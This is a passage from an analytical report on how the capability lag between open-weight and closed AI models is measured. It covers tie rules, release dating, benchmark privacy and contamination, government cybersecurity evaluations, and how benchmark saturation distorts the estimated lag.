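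The lag averages four months over the 148 days. If the open-weight model has to score higher rather than tie, the average rises to six months. The score gap averages 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. On the published scores, it ranged from about 6 points in late January, just after Kimi K2.5 came out, to 9.5 points in March and early April.

Comparing models within the same sample matters because they share many of the errors. Epoch AI defines GPT-5's score as 150, yet the May table gives it an interval from 146.4 to 157.6, which suggests that resampling shifts much of the scale together. Kimi K2.6's interval of 148.4 to 159.3, taken at face value, would allow any lag from zero to more than eight months. A shared shift doesn't change the order of the models, so comparing them within the same sample can be much more precise than comparing their separate intervals.

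The 5% rule favors the trailing model. Suppose the difference between two scores varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 2 points. The trailing model then comes out ahead in at least 5% of samples if it is no more than about 3.3 points behind. Kimi K2.6 would count as level with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and the first significantly better model would be GPT-5.3 Codex, which gives a lag of 2.4 months. With a standard deviation of 1 point the lag would be five months, and with 3 points it would be two. Less precise measurement therefore makes a model appear closer to the frontier. For this reason, the four-month average is best read as close to the shortest lag consistent with the data, and the six-month figure as the central estimate.

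The allowance for ties also explains why the headline figures don't match the frontier's measured pace of 14 points a year. A gap of 8 points and a lag of four months imply a pace of 24 points a year, because the allowance shortens the lag without changing the score gap. The stricter lag of six months implies 16 points a year, which is close to the measured pace.

Epoch AI describes the 2026 gap as slightly larger than the one it found in October, but the two estimates are weak evidence that the gap is growing. The 2026 estimate of four months is well inside the earlier interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and one study averages over score levels while the other averages over days.

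### The lag grows every day

Raschka's measurement from December 2026 shows how much the lag depends on the date used to calculate it. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to find when a publicly available closed model had first reached the level of each major open-weight release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first model to reach that level. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, but its lag had grown to 93 days even though neither model had changed.

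The lag of a whole group therefore rises by one day per day and drops when the group releases a better model. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, the best open-weight model was 173 days behind by the ECI look-up. The lag had grown to 255 days by 19 April, and the release of Kimi K2.6 the next day cut it to 153. GLM-5.1 came out between the two Kimi releases but didn't reduce the lag, because it scored 0.06 points below GPT-5.

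An average over release days measures the lag only at its low points, so an average over all days is higher, by about half the usual time between records. Kimi K2.5 held the open-weight record for 83 days, so its average lag over that period was about 41 days longer than its lag at release. Raschka's release-day figures, such as 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, therefore do not belong in the same trend line as a daily average like Epoch AI's four months.

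A developer can also shorten its average lag just by releasing more often. The lag grows between records and drops at each new one, so two small updates that each set a record for the group produce a lower average than one large update, even if the developer reaches the same level on the same day.

### Looking back and looking forward

All of these procedures measure how long ago the frontier was at the trailing model's level. The trailing developer will take equally long to reach today's frontier only if both developers keep the same pace and the lag stays constant.

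GPT-5 is a good example of how far apart the two can be. On its release day, 7 August 2025, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's May 2026 scores was Qwen3-235B-A22B Thinking, at 145.81. The frontier had passed that level with o3 113 days earlier, so the backward lag was 3.7 months. Anyone who took this for a waiting time would have expected an open-weight equal of GPT-5 by late November. In fact Kimi K2.6 was the first to score above 150, and the wait was 8.4 months. (GLM-5.1 missed by a hair after eight.)

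Mozilla's figures give a shorter forward lag than backward lag. In its fit, time horizons double every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The backward lag is 4.4 months, the time closed models took to cover the 0.8 doublings between the two groups. Open-weight models would cover the same 0.8 doublings in 3.1 months at their faster pace, which is the forward lag. If both trends continued, the groups would draw level after about 11 months. That forecast depends on the 3.9-month figure, which is based on little data because few open-weight models have measured time horizons.

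Extending a line through past lags is no safer. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a half-joking company blog post, fitted a line to the shrinking gaps on the Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero on that date. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. He used another index by the same publisher, but that is unlikely to account for three months.

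### Gaps that are still open

A forward-looking study also has the problem that it can measure only gaps that have already closed. If an analyst plots how long open-weight models took to match each closed model, and the study ends on 28 May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro can appear only if an open-weight model matched it within 35 days. The most recent lags on the chart are therefore always short, and the trend line slopes down even if the true gap is constant or growing.

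Averaging over the score levels that both groups have reached leaves out the open gaps too. In the October 2025 table, the best open-weight model was DeepSeek-R1 at 139.63, and o3 had been at 144.16 since April. By the end of October this gap was six and a half months old, nearly twice the reported average, and it was still open. It could not enter the average, because the open-weight line had not reached that height. On the May 2026 scores, the first open-weight model to beat o3 was Kimi K2.5, more than nine months after o3's release. (With ties allowed the wait would have been shorter.)

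Two remedies are reasonable. One is to date each gap by the release of the open-weight model that closed it. The set of gaps for any given month is then complete, so an analyst can fairly compare this year's gaps with last year's, but the figure still covers only gaps that open-weight models have closed. The other remedy is survival analysis, which statisticians developed for medical trials in which some patients are still alive at the end. It counts a gap that has been open for 191 days as "at least 191 days" instead of dropping it.

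### Lucky first scores

The frontier is set by the highest measured scores, which random error has usually pushed a little above the models' true capability. If five closed models and two open-weight ones all had a true capability of 150, and each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best closed score would on average be 152.3 and the best open-weight score 151.1. The closed group would appear to lead by 1.2 points, or about a month at the frontier's usual pace, only because it included more models.

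A lucky score also persists, because the staircase never goes down and keeps the score until a later model beats it. The frontier then seems to have reached that level earlier than it did, and every lag measured from that step is too long. New data can correct this, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro lost its record between May and September 2026. An open-weight model that sets a record with a lucky score likewise looks closer to the frontier than it is, and it is likely to slip when more results come in. Closed developers have usually had more models in the tests, so luck probably lengthens the measured lag overall, by an amount that varies between benchmarks.

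### What a reported lag has to state

The calculation starts with choosing a scale and a version of it, because the choice can change the lag. On the Progress Index, Raschka found that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, counting from GPT-4o in May 2024. The May 2026 ECI table puts the Llama model 0.14 points above GPT-4o, so the lag is counted from Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead and falls to 33 days. For the original DeepSeek-R1, the lag is 130 days on the Progress Index and 34 on the ECI. Neither scale is clearly wrong in these cases. A small difference in scores changed which frontier model each was matched to.

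The lag can also differ on narrower tests. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity tasks, but only the seven-month-old Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. The measured lag also depends on whether developers could have trained on the questions, so a report should name the benchmarks.

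A report also has to make clear:

- Who is trailing whom. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both figures refer to released closed models.
- Which dates count. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so a model that matches o3 gains or loses almost four months depending on the choice. For an open-weight model, the day the weights became public may differ from the day the developer's own service offered the model.
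- The rule for having caught up, and in particular what happens to ties. This alone separates Epoch AI's four months from its six.
- The day of the measurement or, for an average, the period and whether it runs over days, releases or score levels.
- A range. An interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months tells a reader much more than "about three months".

A checkable statement of Kimi K2.6's lag would be that it was released on 20 April 2026, 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro, the first released closed model with a score at least as high in the May 2026 ECI table, with no allowance for ties. The lag was 195 days counting from the last record it had beaten.

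## Choosing the tests and running them fairly

The choice of benchmarks can double the measured lag, even if the models, dates and arithmetic stay the same. The most direct evidence is *How far behind are open models?* (2026), a study posted on the forum LessWrong by a team that includes Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs the WeirdML benchmark. The study compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The best open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones.

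### How the study counted

The team used the threshold method, with thresholds set every five percentage points on most benchmarks and at time horizons in minutes on METR's tasks. DeepSeek-R1, for example, passed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview became the first model to reach them. If the same two models were being compared at several thresholds of one benchmark, the team counted only one of those thresholds to avoid duplicating data from a single large jump.

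Not every model was tested on every benchmark, so the team excluded any crossing where a missing model would probably have changed the gap a lot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the first round of judgements and recorded its reasons. The team overruled it in several cases, always to include a crossing it had rejected. About 110 crossings remained. Because the corrections all went one way, they could bias the result, but the team published its data, code and reasons, so a sceptic can redo the selection.

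Counting lags by threshold gives longer lags than a simple look-up would, and the gap of about ten months at the release of Kimi K2.5 comes from one data point. The 8 to 10 months therefore can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's four-month average. Comparing private and public benchmarks is safer, because the team treated both sets the same way.

The gap has also changed in roughly the same way on both sets. It was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. The two sets have no benchmark in common, so the team takes the similarity as a sign, though not proof, that the trend is real.

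### Who ran each test

The team also checked where the scores came from. Only six of the 17 benchmarks passed without reservation:

| Source of the scores | Public benchmarks | Private benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One independent evaluator, same setup for every model | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons |
| Mostly so, with a reservation | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
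| Largely developers' own or submitted scores | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | None |

About 70% of the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, came from developers' own reports. For Humanity's Last Exam, the team's main data source had almost no open-weight Chinese models, so the team added five by hand, partly from the developers' own figures. Those five account for every first crossing of a score threshold by an open-weight model on that benchmark. Developers naturally pick settings that suit their own models, so self-reported scores can make open-weight models appear to cross a threshold too early, which shortens the measured lag.

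The private benchmarks may instead overstate the lag. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish the ARC-AGI questions it uses for testing, but it has to send them to a model to test it. It sends them to closed models through their developers' own services and to open-weight models through outside hosts, so only the closed developers have had a chance to see them. If OpenAI or the other closed developers benefited, closed models crossed some thresholds too early, making the lag measured on private benchmarks too long.

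The two sets also differ in subject. The public benchmarks are mostly contest mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and ordinary coding. The private ones include abstract puzzles, trick questions, very long stories and research-level mathematics. The team found the largest gap in its reasoning category, but all three benchmarks in that category are private, so it couldn't separate the effects of subject and secrecy. Some of the doubling is probably due to subject.

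### Which way each explanation pushes

Suppose a closed model first reaches 50% on a benchmark through real ability in March, and an open-weight model does so in July, so the true lag is four months. If training on similar questions lifts an earlier open-weight model to 50% in May, the measured lag falls to two months. If instead a closed model reaches 50% in January because its developer had seen the questions, the measured lag rises to six months.

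The team's explanation for the short lag on public benchmarks is of the first kind. It suspects that open-weight developers fail to filter benchmark questions out of their training text, train deliberately for the tests, or both. Either would shorten the lag if they did it more than closed developers do. Private benchmarks are probably affected too, though less, because a developer can train on the same type of task without having the questions. The team therefore guesses that the lag on real work is even longer than 8 to 10 months, but says this is speculation.

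The way open-weight models are hosted increases the private lag. Testers with secret questions don't want to send them to a developer who might keep them, so Ihle's team, METR and Epoch AI run these models through outside companies that promise to store nothing. Epoch AI, for example, lists runs of Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 through Fireworks, and of GLM-4.7 through Together. Such hosts sometimes have bugs that make a model slightly worse, and a small loss is hard to notice. The study gives no estimate of how many months this adds to the lag.

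### Two months or eight

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart within the US government's standards agency, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

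CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It fitted the scores with item response theory, as the ECI does. Unlike the ECI, CAISI's fit used results on individual questions, which Ho and colleagues didn't have for many benchmarks, and gave every question the same slope. It covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. Each additional 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times those of V4 Pro.

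The individual scores explain how two months and eight can describe one model. On five science and mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro was somewhere between one point behind Opus 4.6 and five points ahead of it. It was behind on the other four:

- by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified;
- by 14 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of cybersecurity puzzles;
- by 16 on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language;
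- by 17 on ARC-AGI-2.

V4 Pro kept up on questions with short answers but fell behind on long computer tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. Several of the science and mathematics tests were also too easy to separate the best models. Bad hosting is unlikely to explain V4 Pro's low scores, because CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. The use of private tests doesn't fully explain them either, because V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, though CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks.

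The weight given to each test also affects the result. CAISI weights its five fields equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine benchmarks used for V4 Pro, so it counted for as much as three mathematics contests together. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but the benchmarks behind that figure included no abstract reasoning. Both the model and the tests had therefore changed when the gap fell from eight months to six, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

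Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, which would make the lag two months at most. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has more independent measurements than any other field. AISI's comparison, published in July 2026, used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each covering a narrow skill. AISI graded 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was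 five months older.

The other kind of test was a simulated computer network, in which a model must work through a long chain of steps without help. The main one has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier when it came out, so V4 Pro's lag was at least seven months.

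AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The results also don't show why a model stops. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, perhaps because it lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI says it made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, which probably makes their measured lag slightly longer.

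With CAISI's results and the Intelligence Index, there are now five measurements of the same model on its release day:

| Tests | Closed model at the level of GLM-5.2 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, 70 short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
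| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

The longest lag is about twice the shortest, although all the estimates are for the same model and date. The two government bodies agree closely where they tested the same field with tasks of similar length.

AISI's figures also show a different trend from the LessWrong study's. AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the gap on its tasks has since narrowed. The LessWrong study found that the gap had grown since January 2025. Both may be right, because Chinese developers have put special effort into cybersecurity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

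That article also shows how misleading a single benchmark can be. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. It beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had no lag on that test. In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, placed the same model six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a version of the index for cyber capabilities. Epoch AI had built the first version from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw rather than find one. Some of the six to seven months may be elapsed time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from October, but Z.ai had announced the model in August, when its lag would have been up to two months shorter.

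The newest measurement is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed model from June, which came out about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same since July. Raschka had found the same model only 64 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out.

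### Furniture

Epoch AI also has a benchmark on furniture assembly, a task far removed from coding. It began at a staff retreat, where the team laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture. Epoch AI says the team gave AI systems the instruction manual and asked at which step each part is first used. The finished benchmark uses 60 photos from three builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about seven months behind.

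The seven-month lag on this visual test is a rough estimate because the test has so few photos. If each photo counts as one question, chance alone typically moves a score five or six points up or down. The frontier was gaining about five points a month, so an error of that size in one score shifts the lag by about a month. Even so, seven months is well above the three or four that general indexes usually give.

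### What a general index is still good for

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages and other user interfaces in tests by the evaluator Arena. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On AISI's 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten, compared with six and seven for the two strongest models. Building web pages and working through a network are different skills, so the results are compatible, but anyone who read only one would have badly misjudged the model.

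In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objects to treating the gap as a single distance. He thinks open-weight models will keep trailing closed ones, but that one number hides which abilities make up the difference. The tasks that matter change every 12 to 18 months. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for new practice tasks, and developers close behind them buy similar ones later for much less. Chinese developers can therefore keep up on anything that resembles a test in a popular index. Lambert expects them to struggle more with specialised work in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where data is more private, though he concedes that evidence about these fields is very limited.

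Lambert presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks, but he calls it naive to attribute their results to overfitting. Open-weight models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but they do unexpectedly well on plenty of other obscure tests. He finds them less robust in use, for instance with very long inputs. Closed models can also disappoint in use despite high scores. Gemini 3 scored superbly, but hardly anyone used it for the agent tasks Lambert cares about.

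He returned to the subject in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), when Z.ai announced the model. He notes that Z.ai's index scores affect its share price, and that many developers buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. He still considers the published scores "the real deal". He thinks the gap is small mainly because Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic spend months on testing. He also thinks GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its American rivals. The flagship GLM models have not been able to process images, so the open-weight leader in cybersecurity could not have taken the furniture test.

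General indexes are still useful. CAISI's eight-month estimate also comes from one, so it differs from shorter estimates because of which tests are included and how they are weighted. Pooling many tests also limits the effect of any single result, such as the CyberGym score. And the popular indexes cover nearly every important release, while the government bodies test only a few selected models. General indexes are better evidence of whether the gap is growing or shrinking than of its size, because an index that understates the lag of open-weight models by three months will still show whether they are catching up, as long as the bias stays the same. The bias would change if developers began to train harder for the index, but the agreement between public and private trends in the LessWrong study suggests that this hasn't happened on a large scale, at least up to early 2026.

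### Conditions to check

The first thing to find out about a test is how private its questions are. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps it unpublished, while the ARC-AGI-2 questions have passed through commercial services. Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes. Such mistakes are common enough to worry about. Mantell and Stewart report that of eight benchmarks Epoch AI reviewed in October 2026, one passed, three were flawed and four had too little information for a verdict.

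A lag estimate is more reliable if one evaluator tested both models in the same way. Even then, a model's scores can differ slightly between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity benchmark, in CAISI's report of 8 July, and 24% in the joint report with AISI two weeks later. In the second report, Kimi K3 led GLM-5.2 by only eight points.

The tools and instructions around a model can matter more than that. To do long tasks, a model needs a program, often called a scaffold, that lets it run commands and returns the results. CAISI used the same basic scaffold for every model. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because the scaffold, instructions and token limits differ. For the mathematics tests, it used a short prompt that Z.ai recommends, which tells the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5 to 10% lower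 without it. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on the OTIS contest, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8, and a loss of that size would take it to about the level of Opus 4.6. CAISI also tested closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, so its figures measure what those models can do, which may be more than their customers get.

For open-weight models, a report should name the host and the version. Hosts often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which can make the model slightly worse. CAISI tested a version of GLM-5.2 compressed this way because Z.ai seems to serve the same version to its own users. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the compression hadn't caused any important loss.

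The token budget may affect results more than any other setting. The Decoder reported on a study by Lyptus Research, which measured time horizons on 291 cybersecurity tasks and found open-weight models about 5.7 months behind. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That increase is 1.76 doublings, which equals about ten months of progress because horizons in the study had been doubling every 5.7 months. Almost every lag in this section is smaller than that, so a tester who gave two models different budgets could easily create a lag or hide one. Equal budgets don't fully solve the problem, because one model may make better use of extra tokens than another. AISI checked for this by repeating its comparison on a larger set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

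## How benchmark saturation distorts the lag

Benchmarks stop separating models as scores approach the maximum, so a tester can get a lag wrong by half a year even with secret questions and the same settings for every model. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, offers a way to detect this by calculating how widely scores on a benchmark spread among models released around the same date. When the spread falls to zero, the benchmark is saturated. Benchmarks saturate at different times, so the set of useful tests keeps changing.

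### From percentage points to months

The curve that links capability to score is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. If s is the score as a fraction and α is the benchmark's slope, one extra point of capability raises the score by about α × s × (1 − s), which is the derivative of the sigmoid. Conversely, an error of e in the score becomes a capability error of about:

e / (α × s × (1 − s))

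An error of one percentage point matters about 25 times as much at a score of 99% as at 50%. The effect of an error is inversely proportional to s × (1 − s), where s is the score, and this product is 0.0099 at 99% and 0.25 at 50%.

To convert this to months, the table uses a slope of 0.1 per ECI point, which is between the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, and the frontier's measured pace of 14 points a year.

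| Score | Effect of a one-point score error, in ECI points | In months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 8.7 |

The curve is symmetrical, so a score of 5% is as uninformative as one of 95%. The bottom row is only a rough guide, because the curve bends a lot within that last percentage point. A model that should score 99% and gets 98% loses 7 ECI points, or six months. If it gets 100%, the formula has no finite answer. CAISI's score of 98.6% for GLM-5.2 on the OTIS mathematics contest is in this range, so the contest is of very little use for comparing GLM-5.2 with anything stronger.

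On a test of 200 questions, one percentage point is two questions, and a wrong answer key or a badly formatted prompt can easily lower a score by that much. Chance does less harm than the factor of 25 suggests, because chance errors shrink as scores approach 0% or 100%. With 200 questions, chance typically moves a score by 3.5 percentage points at 50% but only 0.7 at 99%. Those shifts equal 1.2 and 6 months, so chance matters about five times as much at 99% as at 50%.

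A steeper slope reduces all these errors in proportion, but the test also saturates sooner. The frontier score takes a little over three years to rise from 50% to 99% at a slope of 0.1, and about 20 months at 0.2.

### Ceilings

Suppose the frontier model has an ECI of 160 and the trailing model 152, a gap of 8 points, which is the average Edwards and Emberson found for early 2026. On a test of difficulty 156 with a slope of 0.1, they score 60% and 40%. On a test of difficulty 120 with the same slope, they score 98% and 96%, so most people would call them equal.

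How saturation distorts the lag depends on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. If ties count, the trailing model matches today's frontier and the lag shrinks to almost nothing. The lag also shrinks if an analyst divides a two-point gap by the pace at which scores used to rise. A third method is to look up the first closed model that scored above the trailing model. Every closed model of the past year may have scored between 95% and 98%, so chance determines which one the look-up picks, and the resulting lag can be much too short or much too long.

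The real ceiling may also be below 100%, because errors in a benchmark limit the score that even a perfect model can get, as Ho and colleagues note. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the record scores on five benchmarks and estimated that MMLU would level off at 94% and GPQA Diamond at 92%. These estimates are rough, since they rest on seven and eight record scores, and the same method gave an impossible ceiling of 104% for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. But if MMLU's ceiling is 94%, one percentage point at a score of 93% corresponds to nearly nine months of lag. An analyst who assumed that scores could rise to 100% would put it at 1.3 months.

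*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) describes a leaderboard where this may already have happened. Amin collected scores, mostly reported by the developers themselves, for 34 models released up to March 2026. The five best coding models were within 1.3 percentage points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. They scored only about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a level at which a sound test should still separate models well. Either they had nearly the same skill, or the test's real ceiling isn't far above 80%.

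GPQA Diamond, which Amin treats as the test that still has room, was already close to saturation in Amin's data. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.3%, less than a point below the ceiling that Krakauer estimated, and Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its Intelligence Index in September. Amin cites *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that half of all active benchmarks no longer separate frontier models.

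### Floors

On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25%. The useful range therefore starts at 25%, and a score of 30% is as uninformative as a score of 95% on a test where guessing doesn't help. With the slope and pace used above, one percentage point near 30% again corresponds to 1.8 months.

Floor effects mostly cause trouble when an analyst applies today's tests to old models. yaroslavvb scored models of every date on one version of the Intelligence Index, whose tests are hard enough for 2026 models. The 2023 models all scored low, and their order was noisy. Solar Mini came out ahead of Mixtral 8×7B, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-72B, and would have counted as the best open-weight model of early 2024. yaroslavvb knew that the other three were stronger and removed Solar Mini by hand. An automatic calculation would have kept it and used the wrong model to measure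 the lag for those months.

### Two curves from June 2026

yaroslavvb's chart, from 17 June 2026, covers the 23 open-weight models that set a record for their group, out of 324. Their lag peaks at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, which only equalled Claude 3 Opus. It then falls to between 2 and 3.5 months, with a low of 2.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Haselhorst found the fall at the end of the original chart odd. He redrew the chart with ECI scores and got a clearly different curve. By the same look-up in the May 2026 ECI table, the leading open-weight releases of January to April 2026 were five to eight months behind the frontier, about twice as far as on the Intelligence Index.

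Haselhorst suggested that the index lacks a logistic correction. That can be only part of the explanation, and only if the correction is applied to each test before averaging. The look-up depends only on the order of the models, which correcting the finished index scores would not change.

In a hypothetical example, two tests each have a slope of 0.1, with difficulties of 120 and 155. Model P scores 99% on the easy test and 40% on the hard one, while model Q scores 89% and 48%. P leads by one percentage point on a plain average, but a least-squares fit of the sigmoid to the same four scores puts Q ahead by about 2.6 ECI points, or two months. P's ten-percentage-point lead on the easy test has little effect on the fit because the sigmoid is almost flat near its top.

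GPQA Diamond was nearly saturated by June and still part of the index, so saturation may have affected yaroslavvb's curve. But the index and the ECI also use different tests, and nobody has separated the effect of that difference from the effect of saturation. The ECI look-up is closer to Edwards and Emberson's stricter average of six months than to their four-month figure, which counts ties as catching up.

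### A new set of tests for each era

Another response to saturation is to give up on a single scale. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the history of language models into three eras and test each with benchmarks from its own time:

- Early scaling, 2022 to 2024: four tests of knowledge, school mathematics and short programs, including GSM8K and HumanEval.
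- Reasoning, 2024 to 2025: harder tests such as the AIME mathematics contest and Humanity's Last Exam.
- Agentic, from 2025: four tests of long computer work, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE.

They ran most of the tests themselves. Within each era, they scaled the results so that the best was 100, then averaged the tests with equal weights. At the start of the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama-2-70B scored 39.9, a gap of 35.8 points. At the start of the second era, the gap between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 was only 12.1 points.

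These relative scores can't be converted into a continuous series of lags. A point in the second era is a share of a different best result on different tests, so the two gaps don't have the same unit, and no single rate of frontier progress covers both eras. Cloutier and colleagues report months only for how long open-weight models took to match the closed models that opened an era. That took 8.5 months in the second era. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

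The analysts conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era and call the trend "remarkably consistent". But six months is well over half of 8.5 months, and three eras are weak evidence of a trend. The analysts also choose where each era begins, and they start the third with Opus 4.5 although GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests.

Splitting benchmarks into separate eras doesn't remove their ceilings either. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on the first era's tests against 95.5 for GPT-4o, and Cloutier and colleagues count the gap as closed, but yaroslavvb's measure of the lag reaches its maximum of 9.8 months at this same release. By then OpenAI had shipped o1-preview, the model that opened the second era, whose advantage was on harder problems than those in the first era's tests.

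### What stitching repairs

Fitting many benchmarks together, as the ECI does, helps correct for saturation because saturated benchmarks automatically lose influence. Suppose a model scores 50% on one test and 99% on another, and both tests have a slope of 0.1 and a known difficulty. If the 99% score were the only one, an error of one percentage point in it would move the model's ECI by ten points. In a least-squares fit to both scores, the same error moves it by less than 0.02 points, while a one-point error in the 50% score moves it by 0.4. A saturated benchmark therefore does little harm as long as the model also has a score in the middle of another test's range.

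To ensure this in its separate indexes of fields such as mathematics, Epoch AI requires a model to have normalised scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field. In the table above, a 95% limit keeps the effect of a one-point error in any of those scores below two months.

If only two benchmarks are available and they disagree, however, there is no third to suggest which is wrong. The rule can also exclude the models that people most want to compare. For example, a model that scores 97% on every mathematics benchmark gets no mathematics score.

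Adding harder tests is the obvious solution, but models score near zero on them at first, and such scores barely constrain a test's difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them and most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. If the best model, at ECI 160, scores 2% on a new test, a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 199 would explain the score, but so would a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of about 179.

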